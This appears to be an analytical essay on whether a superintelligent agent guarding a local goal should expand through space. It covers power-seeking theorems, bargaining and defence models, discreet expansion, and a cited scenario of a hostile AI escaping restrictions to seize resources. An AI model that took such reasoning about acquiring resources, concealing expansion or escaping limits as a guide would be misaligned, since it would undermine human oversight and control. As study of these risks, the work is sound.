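Suppose one civilisation taxes its interior more heavily than its neighbour does and moves the proceeds to the border faster. It eventually has a much larger force there. If defence doesn't have too great an advantage, the stronger side can start taking territory. The weaker side may be so sure of losing that it surrenders or flees without a fight. The attacker then loses little and can keep advancing at about 2 per cent of the speed of light.

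Hanson estimates that the expansion of the universe will permanently separate clusters of galaxies in roughly 100 billion years. In that time, a front moving at 2 per cent of the speed of light would cover 2 billion light-years if space were not expanding. Hanson thinks this might be enough to conquer a neighbouring civilisation completely.

Where three equally matched civilisations meet, two could ally against the third and share what they take. As they advance, the border may bend so that each ally partly surrounds an opponent, which makes further attacks easier. Civilisations may prefer allies like themselves, which gives each a reason to seem similar to its neighbours.

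A civilisation would have to decide how seriously to take this danger long before it knew much about any particular neighbour. Many might therefore build strong governments, tax their interiors heavily and send enormous resources to the border. If two equally prepared civilisations then met, most of those resources might be wasted. Hanson names five conditions that could together lead to the waste of much, or perhaps most, of what is available:

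- A. Civilisations make plans as a whole and care about the very long term.
- B. They can move military resources quickly and cheaply, but can't easily convert them back to civilian use.
- C. Defence has only a small advantage over attack.
- D. Governments are strong enough to tax the interior and send resources to the border.
- E. Governments are too weak to stop their own side from fleeing or surrendering to an overwhelming attacker.

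Conditions D and E are hard to combine because the same government must be able to tax distant regions for billions of years but unable to make its forces hold the border. Condition C is also doubtful between galaxies, where a prepared defender seems to have a large advantage. Condition B allows only very slow reinforcement. At 2 per cent of the speed of light, resources from 500 million light-years inside a territory would take 25 billion years to reach the border.

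Hanson's scenario concerns wars between expanders, but it suggests another reason for an agent with a local goal to expand. Territory would give the agent time that it could use to prepare, negotiate or move its garden. A front moving at 2 per cent of the speed of light would take 5 billion years to cross 100 million light-years of territory, but only 250 years to reach the agent's home from a star five light-years away. But expanding would also give the agent a long border and its neighbours a reason to arm against it.

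### A model of when agents seize resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, argued more generally that agents take whatever they can use. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. An agent chooses what to do in each one, and its actions can use up or produce resources. It values the final state of each region separately and adds up the results. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes this total.

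The important idea is the "cheap lunch", a plan for a region that gives back all the resources it uses and produces some new ones. Building solar panels is an example if the panels eventually collect more energy than it took to make them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares considered an agent that is indifferent to a region where it could gain more resources than it uses. They proved that if the agent can fit gathering those resources into one of its best plans, then at least one of its best plans takes resources from the region. If those resources also let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, all its best plans take resources from the region. This second result still holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is large enough.

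They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which starts as a 0, a 1 or a disordered X. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, turning it into an X, to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. In a region it doesn't care about, it burns every bit or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to change. It also changes the regions it cares about, turning bits into 1s where it can and burning almost all the rest.

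These results apply better to an expander than to an agent with a local goal. If the agent can fully satisfy its goal at home, extra resources don't improve the result, so the theorems show only that taking them may be as good as leaving them. The agent's reason to expand is the risk that somebody will destroy what it values at home, and the model leaves out that risk because it has no random events and no rival that makes its own decisions. An expander that always wants more would take the agent's star system whenever doing so produced a net gain.

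Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent will trade and cooperate, but only while this gains it more than force would. This follows from the assumption that the agent always chooses its best plan. The theorems don't show that force is usually better. The model treats other agents as part of the region they occupy, and can include them only if the agent can predict their responses.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems would not apply if a neighbour's defences made conquest use more resources than it produced. They accept that such defences could protect a region, but think it implausible that humans could protect the Earth this way from a superintelligence, because the Earth has so much usable energy. Such protection is more plausible for a star system that another superintelligence has spent millions of years fortifying.

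Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* includes their work among several recent attempts to show formally that artificial agents are likely to seek power. Tarsney's caution about ranking options by how much power they give applies here. A million thinly held galaxies contain far more resources than one fortified star system, but the fortified system may give an agent more force in the one place it cares about.

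### Bargaining over something very small

The Nash solution gives a weak civilisation a small share, but a small share may be all that an agent with a local goal needs. Suppose the agent is certain to lose its garden in a war, and the garden is worth *g* to the expander. Let *L* be how much worse off the expander would be after a war than if it received the whole star system peacefully. The two sides can agree on a lottery in which the agent keeps the garden with probability *k* and the expander gets everything else. The agent then gains *k* compared with war, and the expander gains *L* − *gk*. The Nash solution maximises

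*k* × (*L* − *gk*)

This product is largest at *k* = *L*/(2*g*), or at *k* = 1 if *L*/(2*g*) is greater than 1. The agent therefore keeps the garden for certain if war would leave the expander worse off by at least twice the garden's value. If the garden uses a billionth of the system's resources, a loss of two billionths of those resources is enough.

Nash assumed that both sides are equally good at bargaining, which may be too generous to the agent. Kıbrıs describes a version that gives each side a weight for its bargaining power. If the expander has 99 per cent of the weight, *L* must be at least 100 times the garden's value, which is still only a ten-millionth of the system.

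A weak disagreement point therefore does much more harm to an agent that wants half the galaxies than to one that wants a garden. The second agent would still have to trust the expander to keep the agreement, and would need enough defence that fighting it would use up some of the expander's resources.

### How much defence would keep an attacker away

A contest function can show how much defence is enough. Suppose the agent spends *d* units of resources on defence, and each unit counts for as much as θ units of attacking force, so θ is the defender's advantage. The attacker sends a force *f* and wins with probability *f*/(*f* + θ*d*). Let *v* be the value of the prize to the attacker, and *c* the value of a unit of force in its best alternative use. The attacker chooses *f* to maximise

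*v* × *f*/(*f* + θ*d*) − *c* × *f*

Adding a very small amount of force raises the first term, the expected winnings, at a rate per unit of

*v*θ*d*/(*f* + θ*d*)²

This rate falls as the force grows, so it is highest when *f* is zero, where it equals *v*/(θ*d*). If even that is no more than *c*, no attack is worthwhile. The attacker therefore stays out when

θ × *d* × *c* ≥ *v*

If the defender's advantage is 10 and a unit of force would be worth 1 unit if used elsewhere, defence worth a tenth of the prize is enough to deter an attack. The table shows the attacker's best choice for a prize worth 100.

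| Resources spent on defence | Force the attacker sends | Attacker's chance of winning | Attacker's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6 | 68 per cent | 46.8 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 50 per cent | 25 |
| 5 | 20.7 | 29 per cent | 8.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A little more defence can at first provoke a larger attack. The attacker sends more force when the agent spends 2.5 units on defence than when it spends 1, although the attacker is less likely to win.

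The attacker's total wealth affects the condition only through *c*, because even an expander with a million galaxies has to decide whether each unit of force would do more good elsewhere. An expander that has run out of good uses for its resources has a low *c*, which makes it more dangerous.

However, an expander that wants the agent's star system only for its resources would then value the system less too. If extra resources became worth a hundredth as much to the expander, both *v* and *c* would fall by a factor of 100, and the agent would need the same amount of defence as before.

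The harder case is an expander whose force has little other use but which still values the prize. This could happen under Hanson's condition B, where a civilisation that can't turn its weapons back into civilian goods may have large idle fleets. If *c* fell to 0.01 while the prize was still worth 100, the agent would need 1,000 units of defence, ten times the value of the prize. Even if it devoted its whole system to defence, it would be safe only if *c* were at least 0.1. Guarding a border against a rival is a valuable alternative use for a fleet, but that use may disappear if the rivals make peace, so an expander that had just made peace could be especially dangerous to a small neighbour.

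The result also depends on the defender's advantage, and the evidence for that advantage is much weaker between neighbouring stars than between galaxies. If θ is 1, the agent has to spend as much on defence as the whole prize is worth.

More territory would not make it easier to deter an attacker that wants only resources. An agent with 1,000 star systems offers a prize 1,000 times as large as an agent with one, so it needs 1,000 times as much defence. If defenders have an advantage of 10, both agents need to devote a tenth of what they hold to defence.

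The defence the agent needs also depends on the shape of the contest function. A common variant raises *f* and θ*d* to a power *m*, which measures how decisive a difference in strength is. If *m* is 2, the agent needs half as much defence as in the original example. If *m* is very large, the side with more effective force almost always wins, and the agent again needs defence worth about a tenth of the prize.

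But if *m* is below 1, a small force has a surprisingly good chance, and no amount of defence makes every attack unprofitable. With *m* at 0.5 and 10 units of defence, the attacker would send about 9 units and win 23 per cent of the time. Sending a self-copying machine to slip past the agent's sentinels might be an attack of this kind. An agent that can't survive even one defeat might need far more defence than the simple formula gives.

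### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991) observed in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

In a simple example, two sides have 100 units of resources between them. Each divides its own units between fighting and production, and they then share everything they produce in proportion to how much each spent on fighting. If the richer side starts with 70 units and the poorer side with 30, each does best by spending 25 on fighting. They produce 50 units in total and get 25 each, so the poorer side ends up with as much as the richer side. If the poorer side starts with only 1 unit, it spends all of it on fighting and the richer side spends 9. The poorer side then gets 10 per cent of the output, having started with 1 per cent of the resources.

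The richer side could win a larger share by fighting harder, but it would value the production it gave up more than the extra share. An expander with many other projects might leave a small neighbour alone for the same reason. The agent has almost nothing else to do with its star system, so it could devote nearly all of it to protecting the garden.

The example exaggerates how well a small agent would do, because it puts everything that both sides produce at stake. An agent with one star system could hardly compete for the output of 100,000 galaxies. The effect also depends on how decisive conflict is. Hirshleifer found the richer side gains ground only if conflict is decisive enough, and *The Paradox of Power*, a chapter by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith in a handbook of experimental results, gives the same condition. In the example, a side that starts with 10 of the 100 units gets 32 per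 cent of the output if *m* is 1, but only about 7 per cent if *m* is 4.

### An attacker that wants more than the prize

An attacker driven by hatred or fear might value conquest for more than the resources it would gain. Suppose an expander values destroying the agent at 1,000 star systems, in addition to the system it would capture. With a defender's advantage of 10 and *c* equal to 1, the agent needs about 100 systems' worth of defence, which it can't provide from one system.

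Early expansion could help here. Suppose the agent holds *N* systems and spends a fifth of their resources on defence, which is enough to match an attacking force worth 2*N* systems. An attacker would gain the *N* systems, plus a fixed 1,000 systems' worth of value from destroying the agent. The agent is therefore safe once it holds 1,000 systems, because the force needed to defeat it is then worth at least as much as the prize.

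But others may fear the agent more as it grows, because a larger agent is more dangerous. If this fear adds the value of two systems to the prize for each system the agent holds, the prize is worth 3*N* while the defences still count for only 2*N*, so the agent can't become safe by expanding. If it added only half a system for each one held, the prize would be worth 1.5*N* and the agent would be safe at any size, even with one system.

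The agent might also be worth more to an expander intact. In another post in *Our Future*, Hanson argues that expanders that have not yet met one another would badly want to know what to expect, and that quiet civilisations would be among their main sources of evidence. They might give up a lot to preserve a living one if that were the only way to learn from it. But he adds that their technology might give them other ways to learn that would be worse for the civilisation they studied.

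## How much territory a contact strategy still needs

An agent that relies on threats, defences or treaties gives up territory it could have claimed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the resources needed to claim the territory, though the energy needed would have been almost negligible.

### The energy needed to claim other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation with one star could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. Machines would first take Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm around the Sun. If they started with one square kilometre of solar panels and used the energy from each new collector to speed up the mining, they would finish in about 31 years. The swarm would then power fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns, so the probes would need fuel only for braking.

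In the main version of the plan, the machine that has to arrive weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this figure partly because a small acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. They also considered a 500-tonne machine, based on a cautious design from 1980. The table shows how long the swarm would take to power all the launches if it turned a third of the Sun's light into useful energy and the launchers wasted half of that.

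| | Fission rocket for braking | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, as a share of light speed | 50 per cent | 80 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Mass of each probe at launch | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kilograms |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Time to power the launches, 30-gram machine | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Time to power the launches, 500-tonne machine | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

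Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as their weakest assumptions. If fission rockets got half as much energy from their fuel, each probe would have to be about 300 times as heavy, but powering the launches would still take only about six days.

Dust could be a bigger problem. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram can destroy a probe, so the plan is to send 40 probes to each galaxy. If there were ten times as much of this dust, the agent would need about 700 trillion probes for one to reach a galaxy at the edge of the range, and launching them would take the swarm about a year. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that it would then be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the 50 or so galaxies nearest to us.

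If these assumptions hold, reaching an arrangement at contact instead of expanding early would save hardly any energy. Launching probes to 116 million galaxies would take about half an hour of the Sun's output, which is about one part in 90 trillion of what the Sun gives off in five billion years. An agent that used a tenth of that five-billion-year output to defend its home would use about nine trillion times as much energy as the launches. The new territory would need defences too, but the machines there could build them from local matter and energy.

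The case for staying small therefore has to rest on other drawbacks of expansion, mainly what the colonies might do and how others might react to them.

### Copies whose goals change

A colony will protect the garden only as long as it wants to, and later colonies may have different goals. Hanson once modelled settlement as a long series of short hops, with each colony launching the next. The colonies that move on fastest reach new stars first, so after many generations the settlers at the frontier would care about little except speed. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that their probes would fly straight to their destinations and could reach nearly every star in two or three generations, which leaves far less opportunity for goals to drift.

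Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of changing a machine's goal. About one colony in 1,000 would have the wrong goal after 1,000 short hops, compared with two in a million after two long hops. Across 116 million galaxies, the lower rate would still leave 232 with the wrong goal. To expect fewer than one such galaxy, the agent would need an error rate below about 1 in 232 million per copy.

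It could probably do this for simple copying errors, because a machine can carry many copies of its instructions and compare them. Storage is not a constraint, since by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures a gram of diamond could in principle hold about 20 times all the data in the human world.

Changes that come from learning are harder to prevent. A colony that has to design defences and negotiate with strangers must be able to learn, and what it learns might change how it interprets its goal, even if its original instructions stayed intact. A colony a billion light-years away would also see the garden only as it was a billion years ago. If it concluded that the garden had since disappeared, it might see no reason to go on helping.

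### Colonies that become rivals

In a 2018 article for Nautilus, the philosopher Torres argued that settling space could make human extinction more likely. Colonies would adapt to different environments, redesign their own bodies and minds, and develop separate languages and religions. Eventually they might be unable to understand one another, or even to tell whether the others were conscious. That would leave them in a Hobbesian trap, in which each arms itself out of fear of the others.

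On Earth, governments keep people out of this trap because police and courts can act in time. Torres doubts that any government could do so between stars. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach a planet 20 light-years away, and news of its arrival would take another 20 years to get back. Torres also expects deterrence to fail, partly because, as Gwern argued, victims could not trace attacks, and partly because new weapons have often appeared before any defence against them.

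Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, lists several writers who share Torres's pessimism and argue that space colonisation could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post by Danaher, sets out Torres's argument step by step and finds that it supports only the conclusion that settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war. Torres recommends delay using the "maximin" rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule does not help an agent with a garden, because the agent could lose the garden whether it expands or stays home, so it has to consider which choice makes the loss less likely.

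Danaher suspects that isolation would reduce conflict, since colonies 200 light-years apart would not compete for the same resources and would have little reason to care what the others did. *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues that distances too great for a common government would also make war difficult and probably pointless, as the distance between Europe and the Americas once did. That comparison also gives reason for worry, because Europeans conquered much of the Americas once they had the ships to get there.

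In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Ćirković replies to Torres, arguing among other things that natural selection produced aggression and that future minds would probably leave it behind. He may be right about hatred and tribal loyalty, but the trap Torres describes requires only fear, and an agent with no evolved instincts can still have good reason to fear its neighbours.

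Ćirković also denies that anyone could build the galaxy-destroying weapons Torres worries about. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if all their mass were converted to energy, and it would take tens of millions of years. This is reassuring for a civilisation spread across a galaxy, but if a civilisation kept to a small territory, a rebellious colony would only have to destroy that territory.

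Ćirković's point about plunder is more useful to a small agent. Even if settlers had occupied 99 per cent of the galaxy's stars, billions would still be undefended, and a raider would do better to take one of those. But this protection is temporary, because an expansionist civilisation would eventually take the undefended stars too.

Ćirković's objection most relevant to early expansion is that Torres leaves out aliens. In the *Nautilus* article, Torres explicitly assumes that no other civilisation can colonise the universe. If others can, and if Torres is right that settlers tend to fight, a species that stays on one planet leaves the rest of the universe to them and becomes an easy target. Ćirković therefore calls Torres's argument self-defeating.

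Staying home removes the danger from an agent's own colonies but increases the danger from strangers, and either danger could be the larger. The colonies best able to protect the garden are also close enough to threaten it, so the agent can't avoid the problem by settling only distant galaxies.

### Looking dangerous and losing control

Expansion may also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Korhonen expected wars between civilisations to be rare but advised caution about interstellar missions, because others might see the ability to travel between stars as a threat in itself.

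Armstrong and Sandberg draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fear. They imagine civilisations that would all be happy to leave the universe empty, but each worries that another will take it and use the resources against them. A precaution that seems reasonable to one side looks like an attack to the other. Since everyone can foresee this, they argue, nobody has a good reason to hold back, and the safest course is to take the universe first.

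This conclusion depends on expansion having almost no downside, which isn't true if it makes enemies. One suggested way to reduce that risk is to expand discreetly. Small probes are hard to see, a single Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy would probably go unnoticed, and a hidden takeover would be only slightly harder than an open one. But a neighbour that discovered a hidden expansion might be more alarmed than one that had watched an open one.

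A civilisation might also decide against expansion for internal reasons. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that a strong world government would come to see independent colonies as a threat. Such a government might be limiting population growth, restraining economic competition and preventing its citizens' values from changing, and a colony beyond its reach could undo this. Its rulers would also lose status. They might therefore ban interstellar settlement. The ban would put them at a great disadvantage if they ever met expanders, but that danger is perhaps a billion years away and might matter little to them compared with more immediate concerns.

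Hanson points out that a ban on expansion must never fail, because one group that escapes and keeps expanding can cancel out every success. Armstrong and Sandberg think a ruling group determined to prevent escapes might therefore have to expand first and station "police probes" almost everywhere. The desire for control can lead a group either to ban expansion or to expand itself. A single superintelligence with one star system and no disobedient subjects could enforce a ban more easily than a government could, so it has less need to police the universe.

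### Timing and first settlement

An agent cannot count on buying territory after contact. If it waits until it sees a fast expander coming, it will have lost almost all the territory it could have reached in that direction, and strong defences would make the loss permanent. Wiblin expects the long-term division of the universe to depend almost entirely on a land grab lasting a few million years. Forethought adds that even if the owners later traded or gave away star systems, the final division would still depend heavily on the initial one.

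Millidge finds that prepared galaxies are very hard to conquer. An agent therefore has less to fear once it is established, but it also can't take back a galaxy it turns out to need.

If one star system can defend itself, the second point hardly matters to an agent with a local goal, because the agent will never need the territory it has lost. The difficult case is where a galaxy can defend itself but a star system can't. The much shorter warning times between neighbouring stars suggest this could well be the real situation. An expander could then settle all the stars around the agent, and the agent couldn't remove it.

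Early expansion need not start immediately, though. Suppose a rival a billion light-years away sets out now and both sides expand at half the speed of light. If the agent spends a million years testing its machines before launching them, the frontiers meet 250,000 light-years closer to its home, and it loses 0.05 per cent of its reach in that direction. If it waits 100 million years, it loses 5 per cent. An agent could follow Torres's advice to delay for a very long time and lose little territory, provided it used the time to make its colonies more trustworthy.

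Careful testing is worthwhile because a launch is hard to reverse. If the agent changes its mind after a million years, a recall signal needs another million years to catch probes moving at half the speed of light, and 99 million years if they are moving at 99 per cent. A colony whose goals have changed may also ignore the signal. Humanity may likewise want to settle some rules for all its descendants before they are too dispersed to coordinate, according to a discussion on 80,000 Hours.

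### A model of the best amount of territory

A small model can show how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An agent chooses how many units of territory, *R*, to claim before contact. Each unit costs *c*. The chance of a hostile meeting is *p*, the value at stake is *V*, and *K* measures the strength of the threat. If a hostile meeting happens, the agent loses everything with probability *K*/(*R* + *K*), so it is certain to lose with no territory and has an even chance when *R* equals *K*. It wants to minimise the cost of the territory plus the expected loss:

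*cR* + *pV* × *K*/(*R* + *K*)

One more unit of territory adds *c* to the first term and reduces the second by about *pVK*/(*R* + *K*)². The total is smallest when these are equal, which gives

best *R* = √(*pVK*/*c*) − *K*

or zero if this is negative. If *p* is 0.01, *V* is 1,000,000, *K* is 100 and *c* is 1, the square root is 1,000 and the best *R* is 900.

If an arrangement at contact prevents 90 per cent of attacks however much territory the agent holds, *p* falls to 0.001 and the best *R* falls to about 216. If it prevents 99 per cent, the best *R* is zero and the agent should stay home.

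This result depends on how much is at stake. If *V* is 10¹², the agent should claim about a million units without an arrangement. An arrangement that prevents 99 per cent of attacks only reduces this by a factor of ten, to about 100,000, because of the square root. Staying home would be the best choice only if the arrangement stopped all but one attack in 100 million.

An agent that cares only about its garden is probably in this second situation, since it has no better use for its resources and claiming a galaxy takes very little energy. The model then leads to the same conclusion as Bostrom and Arbital, that the agent should keep expanding for very small gains in safety.

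The calculation so far leaves out the danger from colonies. Suppose each unit of territory has a chance *q* of producing a colony that destroys the garden. The expected loss per unit is then *c* + *qV* instead of *c*. The last row of the table uses a *q* of one in a million.

| | No arrangement | Prevents 90 per cent of attacks | Prevents 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V* = 1,000,000, colonies safe | 900 | 216 | 0 |
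| *V* = 10¹², colonies safe | 999,900 | 316,128 | 99,900 |
| *V* = 10¹², colonies risky | 900 | 216 | 0 |

A one-in-a-million risk from each unit reduces the best territory from about a million units to 900. A more valuable garden no longer favours expansion, because it raises the expected loss from colonies by the same proportion as the expected loss from strangers. When *V* is very large, the best *R* is close to √(*pK*/*q*) − *K*, which depends on how dangerous strangers are compared with the agent's own colonies, but not on *V*. The agent should stay home if *p* is no greater than *qK*.

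A stronger threat doesn't always call for more territory either. With the original numbers and safe colonies, the best *R* rises with *K* until both reach 2,500, then falls, reaching zero when *K* is 10,000. Against an enemy that strong, territory improves the agent's chances too little to be worth acquiring.

The model also assumes that *K* stays the same as the agent grows, but a larger territory is worth more to an attacker. If the attacker's force grew in proportion to the agent's territory, *K*/(*R* + *K*) would not change and the agent would gain no safety by expanding.

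### When the arrangement itself needs territory

The arrangements in the table work equally well for an agent of any size, but those that rely on bargaining power may work better for a larger agent. Suppose, with safe colonies and the original numbers, that an arrangement prevents a share *R*/(*R* + 100) of attacks on an agent with *R* units of territory. It prevents none for an agent with no territory, half at 100 units and 90 per cent at 900. The best *R* is then about 485. This is far more than the 216 units the agent needed when an arrangement reliably prevented 90 per cent of attacks, but less than the 900 it needed with no arrangement, so the arrangement still replaces some territory.

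The conclusion reverses if only large holders can get the arrangement. Suppose expanders negotiate only with those who hold at least 1,500 units, and negotiating prevents 99 per cent of attacks. With 900 units and no arrangement, the agent spends 900 on territory and has an expected loss of 1,000, for a total of 1,900. With 1,500 units, it spends 1,500 and has an expected loss of about 6, for a total of about 1,506. The agent should therefore claim two-thirds more territory than it would if no arrangement existed. Qualifying would be worthwhile for any threshold up to about 1,895 units.

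More generally, an arrangement increases the value of extra territory if its success rate rises faster, in percentage terms, than *R* + *K* does. Nash bargaining might meet this condition if an expander ignored very weak neighbours. A hidden second-strike force probably wouldn't, since it needs hiding places more than land. But nobody knows how the success rate actually varies with territory, and the best amount of territory can range from zero to more than a thousand units depending on that relationship.

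### Buffers, sentinels and unused reserves

An agent could claim a territory between one star system and a million galaxies in size, such as a buffer around its home. A sphere with a radius of 100 light-years contains roughly 15,000 stars. If an attacker outside this sphere launched a projectile at 90 per cent of the speed of light, the agent could have up to 11 years' warning, compared with seven months if the attacker were five light-years away. To hit a moving habitat with a beam, the more distant attacker would also have to search an area 400 times as large.

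As the buffer grows, each added star gains less. Doubling the radius takes about eight times as many stars, at least while the buffer fits within the thickness of the galaxy's disc, but it only doubles the warning time and quadruples the area an attacker must search. If each settled star adds a similar risk of rebellion, the agent should stop expanding fairly early.

The one reason to go further is that an agent holding its whole galaxy would have its nearest rival hundreds of thousands or millions of light-years away, and defence seems to be strongest at those distances. The agent would have to occupy or guard perhaps 250 billion stars, but its galaxy would be only one of the 116 million that the slowest probes could reach.

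*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* proposes that defenders should control enough resources to defeat any weapon that someone could build from the rest. The post illustrates the danger with AI systems that protect the Earth but are not allowed to settle space. A hostile AI escapes and uses the resources there to build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth.

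Taken literally, this rule would require an enormous territory, because the rest includes other galaxies. The required territory is smaller if only nearby resources matter and defence has an advantage. If each unit of defence can stop ten units of attack, the agent needs one-eleventh of the resources within striking distance, since the other ten-elevenths would be just too little to overcome it. A commenter on the post adds that large structures in space are fragile, so a defender might destroy a giant laser with far less energy and material than it took to build.

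To destroy weapons before they are finished, an agent needs to watch territory more than own it. It could send a sentinel to every star in its galaxy without developing any of them. With the same losses Armstrong and Sandberg assume, launching a one-tonne probe at a tenth of the speed of light to each of 250 billion stars would take about half an hour of the Sun's output, if the tonne included everything the probe needed to stop. The furthest would arrive within about a million years. Sentinels could report intruders and destroy a few small machines, but they could not hold back an expander that kept sending more machines.

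A third possibility is to claim reserves and leave them unused. The police probes that Armstrong and Sandberg describe could stay hidden and do nothing unless someone tried to build in their territory. Light from even a fast expander a billion light-years away would arrive millions of years before the expander did. If the probes could take a small planet apart in a few decades, they could build serious defences long after they first saw the frontier approaching.

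Dormant machines would avoid some of the drawbacks of ordinary colonies. A machine that is switched off doesn't learn, so its goals can change only through damage or faulty copying. It gives off little heat, so neighbours are less likely to see it. The reserves would also give the agent a real concession to offer an expander.

The expander might not accept that a dormant 30-gram machine on an asteroid gives anyone a claim to a galaxy. It might also mistake the reserves for an ambush, since a machine that can build defences can also build weapons. The agent could make an ambush seem less likely by announcing the reserves in advance, but this would also tell every possible attacker where to find them.
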